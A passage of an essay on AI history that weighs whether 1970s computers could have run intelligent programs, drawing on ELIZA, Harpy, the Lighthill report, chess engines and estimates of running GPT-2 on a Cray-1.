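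Computers kept improving, which helps the argument. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, estimated that the computing power available for a given price doubled every two years before the 1980s, and faster after that. At a doubling every two years, a job that takes T years on today's machine will take T/2^(t/2) years on a machine bought t years from now. Someone who waits t years before starting will finish after

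t + T/2^(t/2) years.

Any job that would take more than about 2.9 years finishes sooner if it is delayed to wait for faster computers. For the 317-year reply, the best delay is about 13.6 years, after which the program would run for 2.9. Someone with a correct program in 1970 and a steady budget for computers could have had a first reply by about 1986.

Most AI laboratories did not keep up with this trend. Moravec reports that their machines stayed at around 1 MIPS until about 1990, because the laboratories moved to smaller and cheaper computers as prices fell. Speeds then rose quickly, which should have made a correct program from 1970 much easier to run. Ottolini (1993), in *Re: Minds, Computers and Searle*, a message to an internet discussion group, estimated that computers had become 10,000 to 100,000 times faster since the early work, and observed that many people saw no faster progress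 in AI as a result. His figure is too high for a laboratory that had started with a PDP-10, since he assumed that the old machines performed only thousands of operations per second. Still, nobody is known to have moved an old conversation program to a new computer and found that it had only needed more speed.

### Too little memory

Linksvayer made an exception for storage. Programmers could work around a small main memory by keeping most of the data on tape or disk. The program would run more slowly, but it would still work as long as everything fit.

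The time lost depends on the order in which the program uses its data. IBM's 3330 disk drive, from the early 1970s, held about 100 million bytes. It took about 40 thousandths of a second to reach a random place on the disk, but from there it could read about 800,000 bytes a second. Main memory took about a millionth of a second per item. A program that used ten million words in the order they were stored could read them from disk in about a minute, compared with ten seconds from main memory. If it used them in random order, the disk would need more than four and a half days. Tape is even slower for random access, because the machine has to wind it to the right place.

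Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University tried the disk method on Harpy, a 1976 program that recognised spoken sentences. Harpy needed about 256,000 words of memory, as much as a PDP-10 could address, much of it for a large network of possible pronunciations. Reddy reported in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that a version with the network in secondary storage ran on a PDP-11 minicomputer about as fast and as accurately as the original did on a PDP-10. The method suits speech because only a few sounds can follow any point in the network, and the programmers could try to store those together. It might suit a program for general conversation less well. Quillian's search spread outward from a word in every direction, so the next definition it needed could be stored anywhere.

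Total storage is a firmer limit. Turing estimated that the imitation game would need 10^9 bits, or 125 million bytes, which would have fitted on two of IBM's drives. Moravec estimated 100 trillion bytes for a human brain, which would have taken a million of them. So if Turing was roughly right about the size of a correct program, it could have run on the machines of the 1970s, though perhaps tens of thousands of times more slowly than on a machine with enough main memory.

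Manufacturers also charged heavily for memory. Reddy worked for IBM in Australia in the early 1960s, and in an interview for ACM, a professional society for computing, he recalled that an IBM 1401 cost about $300,000 with 4,000 bytes of memory and $500,000 with 16,000. The cheaper machine already contained the larger memory, and a mechanic turned one screw to enable it when the customer paid.

### ELIZA

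Interest in a machine that could converse was high. Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (1964) described a fear that computers would become intelligent enough to push most people into a humiliating, inferior role. Darrach (1970) told magazine readers that Shakey, a robot in California, demonstrated that machines can think. According to Moravec, Shakey could identify large blocks and reason about them, though rather unreliably. Journalists who were this impressed by Shakey would very likely have paid attention to a computer that could discuss the news.

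The best evidence about ordinary users comes from ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT and published in 1966. ELIZA looked for a keyword in the sentence a person typed, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. For example, it could answer "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you", reusing whatever words came between "you" and "me". It had no information about what the words meant. Weizenbaum gave it the manner of a psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements into questions.

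In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant to build a tool for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine types to them, not a conversation partner. He had the program imitate a therapist because a therapist can ask a patient to explain almost anything without seeming ignorant. Weizenbaum had already shown an interest in this sort of illusion in 1962, when he published "How to make a computer appear intelligent", an article about a simple game-playing program.

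According to the Computer History Museum, ELIZA captivated users, who read emotion and meaning into the conversations even when they knew it understood nothing, and this alarmed Weizenbaum. He later wrote that his own secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

ELIZA is good evidence that people wanted to talk to a computer, but weak evidence that they would have waited for one. It ran on a time-shared machine that typed its answers almost at once, and much of its charm must have come from that speed. With three hours between replies, users would have had time to notice that each question was only their last statement rearranged. But replies from a program that really understood the conversation would still have been worth reading the next day. The people most likely to wait for them were researchers and the agencies that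 funded research, so their reactions to slow programs matter more than those of ELIZA's users.

### Translation

Machine translation had paying customers who could say exactly what they disliked about it. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), reviewed about a decade of government-funded work. It found that government agencies paid human translators between $9 and $66 per thousand words, and that there was no shortage of translators. Unedited machine translations of scientific texts were mostly decipherable but sometimes misleading or wrong, and the committee complained that they made "slow and painful reading". It saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, and the government soon cut most of its funding for the subject.

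That complaint was about how slowly people read the translations. An editor had to correct the output before anyone could rely on it, and a faster computer would have produced the same bad sentences sooner. The ALPAC report is therefore fairly strong evidence that machine translation needed more than faster computers.

It also suggests how much speed would have mattered to a customer if the translations had been good. An IBM 7090 rented for about $63,500 a month, or roughly $360 an hour over a month of ordinary working days. At that price, $9 buys a minute and a half of computing and $66 buys 11 minutes. A program that took three hours to translate a thousand words perfectly would have cost more than $1,000 to run, for work that a person did for $66 at most. No agency would have used it for everyday work. But it would have removed the committee's main objection, which was quality, and agencies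 would only have had to wait for cheaper computers, which everyone expected.

Pierce made a similar complaint about speech in his 1969 letter "Whither Speech Recognition?". He thought a machine could not transcribe ordinary speech without something like a native speaker's knowledge of the language. Reddy told ACM that a senior director at Bell Labs decided the laboratory should stop working on speech recognition, which set the field back until others resumed the work. In both fields Pierce objected to the programs' errors, and he would presumably have judged a slow but accurate program much less harshly.

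### Weather forecasts

Meteorologists valued a slow program that worked. In the spring of 1950, Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann used ENIAC to calculate how the large-scale flow of air over North America would change in a day. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, and much of that time was spent reading, sorting and printing punched cards.

The method was too slow for public forecasts, which have to be ready before the weather arrives, but the team could still test it on days in early 1949, for which it already had the observations. The forecasts had clear errors but got enough of the broad pattern right to convince other meteorologists, who knew that faster computers were coming, that the method was worth pursuing. By 1955 weather services in Sweden and the United States were issuing forecasts made by computer.

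This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted for a slow intelligent program. The important difference is that nobody had equations for conversation, whereas Charney's team started from equations of motion that physicists already trusted and had to find a simplified form that ENIAC could handle.

An earlier attempt at the same problem went much worse. During the First World War, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson spent nearly six weeks calculating a six-hour forecast by hand. It predicted a change in air pressure of 145 millibars, many times larger than any that happens in six hours, when the real pressure had hardly changed. Richardson published his method and the failed forecast in 1922, and few people developed the method further for about twenty-five years. Much later, the meteorologist Peter Lynch repeated the calculation by computer and found that most of the error came from small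 imbalances in the starting data. After he smoothed these out, Richardson's equations gave a reasonable forecast.

Richardson's case is a problem for the slow-program argument because it suggests that a nearly correct program on a slow machine may look like a failure for decades. He had something close to a correct program and ran it slowly. His colleagues admired the effort but didn't adopt the method, because the one forecast it had produced was absurd. With a computer, he could have varied the data and rerun the forecast until he found the fault. The method had other weaknesses, including a time step that was too long for forecasts further ahead, but he would have run into those sooner too.

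### The Stanford Cart

Moravec's robot vehicle, the Stanford Cart, was a success despite being slow. By 1979 it could find its way round obstacles. Moravec says it took five hours to travel 30 metres, a performance he called "sluglike".

The Cart had no practical use, but people evidently saw its value despite its low speed. Other researchers learned from it, and Moravec spent the next two decades building faster successors. By 2000, on a computer of about 1,000 MIPS, his programs could take in a pair of camera views every second and build a detailed three-dimensional map from them.

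The Cart also shows that a correct program does not always stay correct when it runs slowly. On an outdoor run, the shadows moved while the computer was still working on the last set of pictures, and the program mistook them for fixed objects. Conversation avoids this problem because a typed question stays the same however long the answer takes. The argument that a slow program can still be correct therefore applies better to conversation than to tasks such as driving or catching a ball, where the surroundings change while the program runs.

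### Harpy

Harpy is the best test of how sponsors treated a slow success, because its sponsor had agreed in advance to accept one. In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell recommended a five-year programme of research on understanding speech, and the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA (then often called ARPA), paid for it. The group set specific targets. According to Reddy, the main ones were that a system should accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and get the meaning wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. It could use about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. The group had specified this limit as "a few times real-time" on a machine that ran 100 million instructions per second (100 MIPS), which no AI laboratory had. On a 1-MIPS computer, a program that just met the target would have needed 15 minutes to process a three-second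 request.

Two earlier programs from Carnegie Mellon led to Harpy. Hearsay-I (1972) used separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which proposed and tested guesses about the sentence. It got 69 per cent of sentences wrong over a wide range of tasks. Dragon (1974), by James Baker, combined all of this knowledge in a single network, in which every path was one way of pronouncing a permitted sentence, and searched all the paths at once for the best match. It got 51 per cent wrong but ran 5 to 10 times more slowly. Reddy's group studied why Dragon was more accurate instead of dismissing it for being slow, and Bruce Lowerre kept the network for Harpy but changed the search. At each step, Harpy dropped every path except the best one and those close behind it. This avoided most of the computation but risked occasionally dropping the right path.

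Harpy met the targets in September 1976. It handled requests to a document-retrieval system with a vocabulary of 1,011 words and a 5 per cent error rate in meaning. It needed about 28 million instructions to process each second of speech, a tenth of what the plan allowed, and cost about $5 a sentence. The PDP-10 it ran on executed perhaps a third of a million instructions a second in practice, so Harpy took about 80 seconds to process each second of speech, or around four minutes for a three-second request. Reddy was proud that this was one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget.

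DARPA did not pay for a second five years. A common account says the agency felt cheated because it had wanted a system that pilots could talk to and got one that accepted only sentences in a prescribed form. This account usually dates the cancellation to 1974, two years before Harpy's demonstration, so at least the timing is wrong. The complaint about Harpy's limits is fair, though. It could recognise only the sentences its grammar allowed, and Reddy himself wrote that its design needed a lot of memory and did not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words.

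George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from late 1974 to 1977, gave a more general reason for the agency's attitude in an interview published by DARPA (2007). He had found AI researchers who expected money without submitting proposals or progress reports, and told them he wanted to know what the technology could do for national security now, "not 20 years from now". He asked some of them to identify Morse code operators from their keying, and others to pick out submarines from sonar traces. He also agreed to keep funding basic research. He was talking about AI as a whole, so applying his remarks to Harpy is an inference, but a program that took four minutes and $5 to recognise a request for a document would not have impressed someone with these priorities.

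DARPA returned to speech research in the 1980s. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* credits Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager, with restarting the funding in the middle of the decade around shared tests that let rival programs compete. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that one benchmark in DARPA's large computing programme of that period was understanding speech in real time with vocabularies of 10,000 words. That was ten times Harpy's vocabulary and roughly 80 times its speed. So Harpy's slowness and narrow scope probably both counted against it, but there is no good evidence that slowness was the main reason for the break in funding.

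In 1992 Reddy's group demonstrated a successor, Sphinx II, on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special-purpose circuits, according to an article by Moravec on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. That is close to the 100-MIPS machine the planners had imagined in 1971.

Harpy shows that a program can meet all its targets and still lose its funding. But Harpy answered requests to a filing system. A program that could discuss anything a person typed would have been a far greater achievement, and the military could have used it for work that didn't need an instant reply, such as reading foreign newspapers or intelligence reports. Somebody would very likely have paid to keep it running, at least if replies took hours rather than months.

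### Finding the program

The weakest part of the slow-program argument is its assumption that somebody would have written a correct program if the old machines could have run it. Programs seldom work the first time. Suppose a conversation program starts with a hundred faults, and its author has to see one full reply to find each of them. Finding them all would take 12 days of computing on a machine a thousand times too slow, and 32 years on a machine a million times too slow. The author could save time by testing parts of the program separately, but only if the parts can be judged on their own.

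Reddy counted 10 to 15 major decisions in the design of a speech program, each with 3 to 10 reasonable options, and estimated that this allowed between a million and a hundred million designs. The choices affected one another, so researchers had to judge each one inside a complete, working system. He blamed the field's slow progress on the number of combinations. His group coped by building a series of "throw-away" systems, each meant to teach them about some part of the problem, and keeping whatever worked.

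They could do this because their computers were only moderately too slow. At Harpy's speed, a test on a hundred three-second sentences took less than seven hours, so they could run one overnight. On a machine a million times too slow, the same test would have taken nine and a half years, and nobody would have got as far as Harpy.

If conversation was like this, what we can infer from the absence of a slow conversational program depends on how far short the machines fell. If they were a hundred or a thousand times too slow, researchers could have tried many designs in twenty years, and their failure suggests that they were short of ideas. If the machines were a million times too slow, researchers could hardly have tested any complete design, and they would have failed even if some of their ideas were good. In that case the hardware explanation predicts that no slow program would appear, so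 the absence of one is no evidence against it.

The argument does refute a simple version of the hardware explanation, in which researchers had a working method by the 1970s and lacked only a machine to run it on. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1975), McCarthy wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a project with a good chance of producing it by a given date. He blamed the disappointing progress mainly on wrong or inadequate ideas about method, which had kept people from working on the right problems. But researchers usually find out that an idea is wrong by trying it, which takes longer on a slow computer.

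## Can faster machines help when the number of possibilities explodes?

Many early AI programs searched for a solution by listing every possible next step, then every step that could follow each of those, and so on until they found a sequence that reached the goal. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. This combinatorial explosion is the main theoretical objection to the hardware explanation, because it implies that even an enormously faster computer would have got only slightly further.

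### What a millionfold speed-up buys

If a program has b choices at each step and looks d steps ahead, it has b^d paths to examine. A computer that is S times faster can examine S times as many paths in the same time, which lets it look

log S / log b

steps further ahead. The answer does not depend on d, so the faster computer adds the same few steps to a long search as to a short one.

A chess player has about 35 legal moves each turn, so there are 35 × 35 = 1,225 ways to play the next two turns, one by each player, and about 1.5 million ways to play the next four. Moravec's millionfold increase in computer speed would therefore have let a program look about 3.9 turns further ahead, or about two more turns for each player.

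A better method helps much more than a faster machine. Alpha-beta pruning lets a chess program skip moves that cannot affect its decision, so it still chooses as good a move as it would by examining them all. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves the game level. It then tries move B and finds that one of the opponent's replies wins the program's queen for nothing. B is already worse than A, so the program can ignore the other 34 replies to B.

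The saving is greatest when the program happens to try the best moves first. It then has to examine every move for one player but only one reply to each, so only every second half-move multiplies the work by 35. For an even number of half-moves d, this leaves 2 × 35^(d/2) − 1 final positions. The effective number of choices per half-move falls from 35 to its square root, about 6, so a millionfold speed-up lets the program search 7.8 half-moves deeper.

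| Half-moves ahead | Positions without pruning | Positions with pruning, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |
| 12 | 3.4 billion billion | 3.7 billion |

When a program searches eight half-moves ahead, perfect pruning speeds it up as much as a computer 750,000 times faster would. But pruning only slows the explosion, because each further half-move still multiplies the computation by about six.

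### Lighthill's case against AI

James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, used the combinatorial explosion to argue against AI research. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him, as an outsider, to help decide which AI projects to fund, and he spent two months reading and talking to people. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973), he approved of automation for practical purposes and of computer models of the brain, but he thought the work between them, on general-purpose intelligent programs and robots, had largely failed. He singled out one general cause, a failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion.

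Lighthill's most direct evidence came from programs for proving mathematical theorems. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers had hoped to derive theorems mechanically from the rules of logic. He reported that those most involved now said the explosion of possibilities quickly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful computers. The programs that worked relied on heuristics, rules of thumb taken from human experience of the particular problem.

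He also worried that as a program's store of facts grows, so does the number of ways to combine them. A program that combines facts three at a time has 161,700 possible combinations with 100 facts, and about 166 million with 1,000. A computer a million times faster could handle a hundred times as many facts if the program combined them three at a time, but only about ten times as many if it combined them six at a time. So the objection is strongest for long chains of reasoning and fairly weak for short ones.

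Lighthill applied this to SHRDLU, which he greatly admired. He wrote that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been "just sufficient to make slow conversation possible" about blocks on a table, and that the explosion of possibilities would make it extremely hard to extend the program to a much wider subject. He did not calculate how fast SHRDLU's work would grow, and the explosion had nothing to do with its missing arch.

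Lighthill treated chess as a test case because computer manufacturers had put considerable resources into it. After twenty-five years, the best programs played like experienced amateurs in an English county club, and masters beat them easily. He gave most of the credit for this to the people who had written the evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by features such as the pieces each side has left, and said the computer contributed speed and reliability.

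The report badly damaged AI in Britain, where the academic establishment and the research council lost confidence in the field for almost a decade. Lighthill had also reported that most students of the subject thought it unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge before the end of the century, and they were right.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied to Lighthill in the same volume. He thought the explosion of possibilities was the only serious argument in the report, but said AI researchers had known about it for years. They used heuristics to avoid searching every possibility, and one of the field's aims was to find out how such rules work. He did not mind that people supplied the rules. Lighthill doubted that heuristics could ever cope with a very large store of knowledge. Sutherland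 called this doubt almost "an act of faith", because nobody could yet know.

The view of Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, was closer to Lighthill's. He agreed that understanding ordinary text was a prime example of the explosion of possibilities, and doubted that researchers would find many general principles for using heuristics. His example of a heuristic was to go to London first when travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh, which isn't always right but avoids having to consider every road in Britain.

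Sutherland wanted Britain to buy PDP-10s, and so did Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh. Their main argument was compatibility rather than speed. American laboratories wrote their programs for the PDP-10, and British researchers without one could not run them.

McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), also said that researchers had recognised the explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. In chess, he said, experiments had shown that programs usually went wrong because they had not examined the right line of play, and seldom because they had misjudged the final position. But he thought that master-level chess would take more than better search. A program would probably have to recognise patterns,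 solve simplified versions of a position and divide a problem into parts.

In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet McCarthy £250 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Programs improved more slowly than McCarthy expected, and in 1978 Levy beat the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ points to 1½. The program won one game, the first a computer had won against a master.

### Belle

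Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, proved McCarthy wrong about master-level chess. The Chessprogramming wiki describes Belle as pure brute force. It started in the early 1970s as an ordinary program that examined 200 positions a second. Thompson and Condon then moved more and more of the work into special circuits, and by 1981 it examined about 160,000.

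With perfect pruning, an eight-half-move search took the final machine about 19 seconds. The original program would have needed more than four hours for the same search. Without pruning, the final machine would have needed 163 days. So neither pruning nor faster hardware was enough by itself for a game that allowed only a few minutes a move.

In 1980 Belle tied for first place in the world computer championship with Chaos, a program that examined only the moves it rated as promising. Belle won the playoff convincingly. The survey *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge, and adds that many AI researchers still found the idea hard to accept. Thompson later put Belle's strength at about 2300 on the Elo scale, which is master level.

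The Elo scale rates players by their results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent in games between them, counting a draw as half a win. Thompson used the scale to measure how much each extra half-move of search improved Belle's play, by matching it against copies of itself that searched less deeply. In his first experiment, he used versions that searched from three to eight half-moves ahead and played twenty games between each version and the next. The three-half-move version scored only 4 out of 20 against the four-half-move version. The average gain was 246 rating points per half-move. In the second experiment, Condon and Thompson had every version from four to nine half-moves play every other, 300 games in all, and found an average gain of 217 rating points per half-move.

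These experiments were too small to settle whether the gains shrink as the search gets deeper. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, calculated that each match needed at least 1,000 games, not 20. He ran 14,650 games with the commercial program Fritz 6. Searching seven half-moves ahead instead of six added 169 points, while searching twelve instead of eleven added only 84. So deeper search brings diminishing returns, at least when a program plays against itself, but even the twelfth half-move made a clear difference.

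Each extra half-move multiplied Belle's work by about 5.5, so a gain of 250 points per half-move equals about 100 points for each doubling of speed. Steady gains in strength therefore required exponentially more computation, but computers were also becoming exponentially faster. If their speed doubled every two years, a program could gain 50 points a year with no new ideas.

### Deep Blue

Thompson recalled in 2005 that his rough calculations in the early 1980s had suggested a program would be a contender for the world title if it could look 12 or 13 half-moves ahead. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. That is 1,250 times Belle's speed. At 5.5 times the work per half-move, it buys about four more half-moves, which would take Belle's eight to twelve. (Deep Blue searched some lines much further than others, so this is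 only a rough comparison.)

The explosion was therefore just as severe as Lighthill said, but chess turned out to need only a few more half-moves of search. He was right about how much more computation each further step takes, but his argument didn't cover how many steps a task needs, and in 1973 nobody knew that number for chess.

Most of Deep Blue's speed came from 480 chips that could only play chess. Hsu (1999) reported in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and that a new design could reach about 30 million. He thought one such chip might let a desktop computer beat the champion.

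Desktop computers reached world-champion level at chess mainly through better programs. In November 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, while running on a personal computer. Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* gives Deep Fritz's speed as only 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's. But it looked 17 to 18 half-moves ahead on average in the middle of the game, because its heuristics let it ignore far more of the possibilities.

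### Modern programs on old computers

If programs improved this much, an older computer running a modern program might have beaten Kasparov. Michael Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested this idea. ("Hardware overhang" means that computers can already do more than existing programs get out of them.) Hippke ran 10,000 matches with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, against slowed-down copies of the same program and against older programs. He slowed the copies by limiting how many positions they could examine, then used published speed tests to work out which old computers could have examined that many.

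Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz Intel 486, which went on sale in 1994, reached about 70 MIPS. So on this estimate, an ordinary desktop computer with the right program could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him.

Hippke revised the date a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on old processors instead of converting from MIPS. He now estimated that Stockfish would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1997 personal computer. Personal computers running the programs of their own day did not reach that level until about 2006, so better methods were equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress.

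| Positions examined per move | Stockfish 8's estimated rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 34,000 | 2716 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 8,500 | 2238 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The dates are rough, and Hippke's numbers imply an earlier one. He lists a 386 processor of 1989 at 1,000 positions a second. At three minutes a move, it could examine 180,000 positions, which the table equates with a rating of about 3000, well above Kasparov's. However, the ratings come from games between programs, and no grandmaster has played Stockfish on a 386. In a comment on the first test, Hippke acknowledged giving Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. This probably matters little, since chess programs use most of their memory to store positions they have already examined, and he found that changing the size of that store moved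 the rating by only a few points.

The same table gives a rough idea of how well a modern program could have played in Lighthill's day. A PDP-10 was perhaps a tenth as fast as the 386, so it might have examined 100 positions a second, or 18,000 in three minutes. That would have given it a rating of about 2450, at a time when masters easily beat every program. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed speed. At a quarter of that speed, the rating drops to about 1900, the level of a strong club player. Hippke likewise found that the advantage of modern methods shrinks on very slow machines.

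It seems plausible that early computers could have run a much better chess program, but less clear that anyone could have found that program using those computers. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, often with 30 seconds per player for the whole game. An Intel desktop processor of 2013 examined about 10 million positions a second, 10,000 times as many as the 386. A one-minute game on the newer processor would have taken the 386 a week, and a test of 1,000 games would have taken 19 years. Programmers could have saved time with shallower searches, but an improvement in a shallow search does not always help in a deep one. Thompson's twenty-game matches were about what one laboratory could manage around 1980, and they were too short to detect the small improvements that make up much of a modern program.

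### How much of the progress came from computing power?

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure this share in five fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. (Neil Thompson is not the builder of Belle.) For chess, they collected the ratings and computing power of programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which computing power grew about 100-million-fold and ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings.

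Across the five fields, the share ranged from 49 to 94 per cent. In each, steady improvement took exponentially more computing power. For example, ten times as much computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree and raised protein-folding scores by 6.7 points out of 100.

The 88 per cent for chess is a correlation, so it does not settle how much computing power contributed. Programmers improved their methods over the same six decades that computers got faster, so programs with more computing power usually had better methods too. If a calculation starts with computing power, computing power's share will include some of the improvement due to methods. Some methods also became useful only on faster machines, so the two contributions cannot be separated cleanly.

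Hippke measured the effects of faster hardware and better methods separately in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The chess program Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good desktop processor had become only about eight times faster in those years. Giving the old version eight times the computing power closed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap, depending on which rating list he used, so better methods accounted for the other 50 to 70 per cent. He tested only fast games, and the result covers eight years in which Stockfish improved unusually quickly.

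He also ran Rebel 6, a leading commercial program of the 1990s, on a modern computer. It lost all 1,000 games it played against a current version of Stockfish on the same machine.

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covered a wider range of problems, including chess and Go, factoring large numbers, scheduling and machine learning. Grace found that gains from better methods were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware, which would make them a third to a half of the total.

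These estimates differ on the exact share, but neither contribution is negligible in any of them. They also come mostly from fields already known to need a lot of computing, so they are open to Hanson's objection that such fields provide little evidence about problems limited by knowledge.

Go shows that counting possibilities can be misleading. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, using roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power by Thompson and colleagues' estimate. With some 360 choices per turn, that increase allows only about three more moves of search, even with perfect pruning. AlphaGo succeeded because its neural networks, trained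 on human games and on games against itself, could evaluate positions and suggest moves worth examining.

### From chess to conversation

The number of possibilities seems to grow far faster in conversation than in chess. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^30 ten-word sequences, and a computer a million times faster could extend an exhaustive search by just two words. Grammar rules out most of the sequences, and a program can drop unpromising ones early, as Harpy did with its paths. But Harpy could compare each path with a recording of the speaker's words, while a program looking for a good reply has nothing similar to compare its candidates with.

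Choosing a move in chess is much easier to program than choosing a reply in conversation, because the rules list every legal move and the end of the game shows who won. Even a crude evaluation function that mostly counts pieces is good enough, because a deeper search catches many of its mistakes. Nobody in the 1970s could write even a crude formula for how sensible a reply was, so a faster computer would only have produced more replies that the program could not choose between. Conversation programs were also harder to test, because somebody had to read each conversation to judge it, whereas two chess programs could play each other all night without supervision.

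Some of the hardest problems in language involve few possibilities. In Winograd's sentences about the councilmen and the demonstrators, "they" can refer to only two groups. A PDP-10 could have listed both in an instant, but it had no way to determine which was right.

The explosion is a problem only for programs that search through the possibilities. A program that had somehow absorbed enough knowledge to choose each word well at the first attempt would not need to explore the alternatives. Its work would grow in proportion to the length of the reply, so it could write a million times as much in the same time on a computer a million times faster.

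## Could a modern language model have run, or been trained, on old computers?

Today's language models write without searching through possible replies. McCarthy and Moravec had to guess how much computation a machine would need to hold a conversation. Language models now provide at least one known method, so anyone can calculate how long it would have taken on a 1970s computer. Hobbyists have also run small language models on real old machines.

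A language model is a neural network that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes the text so far and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step compares each token with the ones before it and mixes in information from those that seem most relevant, so the list for "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to. The layer then puts each list through a small ordinary neural network. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a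 large body of text.

### The cost of a token

The network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter to write each token, for one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, 2 to run the network forwards and 4 to work backwards through it after each prediction. Working backwards takes twice as much because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, the program has to calculate how the error depends on the parameters and on each layer's inputs, and each calculation takes about as much work as running the network forwards.

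*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a slightly fuller formula for the cost of running a transformer:

2N + 2 × layers × context × width FLOP per token.

Here N is the number of parameters, the context is the number of tokens the model looks back over, and the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. The second term is the computation needed for attention, and people often ignore it. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, attention typically accounts for less than 10 per cent of the total computation in models like those in the paper.

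### GPT-2 on a Cray-1

The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. It needs 248 million FLOP per token, plus at most 19 million for attention. The Cray-1 could finish one addition and one multiplication every 12.5 billionths of a second, so *The CRAY-1* gives the machine's peak speed as 160 million FLOP per second. At that speed, the arithmetic for one token would have taken about 1.6 seconds, and for a 30-token reply (about 20 words), about 47 seconds.

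Memory would have been a bigger problem than speed. GPT-2's parameters take up 124 million bytes even when compressed to one byte each, but *The CRAY-1 Computer System* lists only 8 million bytes of main memory, so the computer would have had to reread the parameters from disk for every token. One Cray disk delivered about 4.5 million bytes a second, according to *An Analysis of the Cray-1 Computer*, so reading from it would have taken 28 seconds per token and 14 minutes for the reply. A transformer uses its parameters in the same order every time, so the disk could have read them steadily. About 18 disks working at once could have kept up with the arithmetic.

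A later machine, the Cray-1S of about 1979, would not have needed the disks. The manufacturer's brochure, *Cray 1S*, lists up to 4 million words of main memory and 8 million words of slower "buffer memory", or about 96 million bytes in all. Programmers now often compress parameters to four bits each, which loses some quality but would shrink GPT-2 to 62 million bytes. The link from the buffer memory could carry more than 100 million bytes a second, so fetching the parameters would have taken less time than the arithmetic. These figures leave out the work of unpacking the parameters, but a token every few seconds seems realistic.

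Training is another matter. Training GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens takes

6 × 124 million × 10 billion = 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP,

which would have kept a Cray-1 busy at its peak speed for about 1,500 years. The text alone comes to about 40 billion bytes, by the conversion in Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*, and would have filled 400 of IBM's disk drives. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program that does this training in 90 minutes on a server with eight Nvidia A100 processors, for about $20, as Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reports. That is almost nine million times the Cray's speed.

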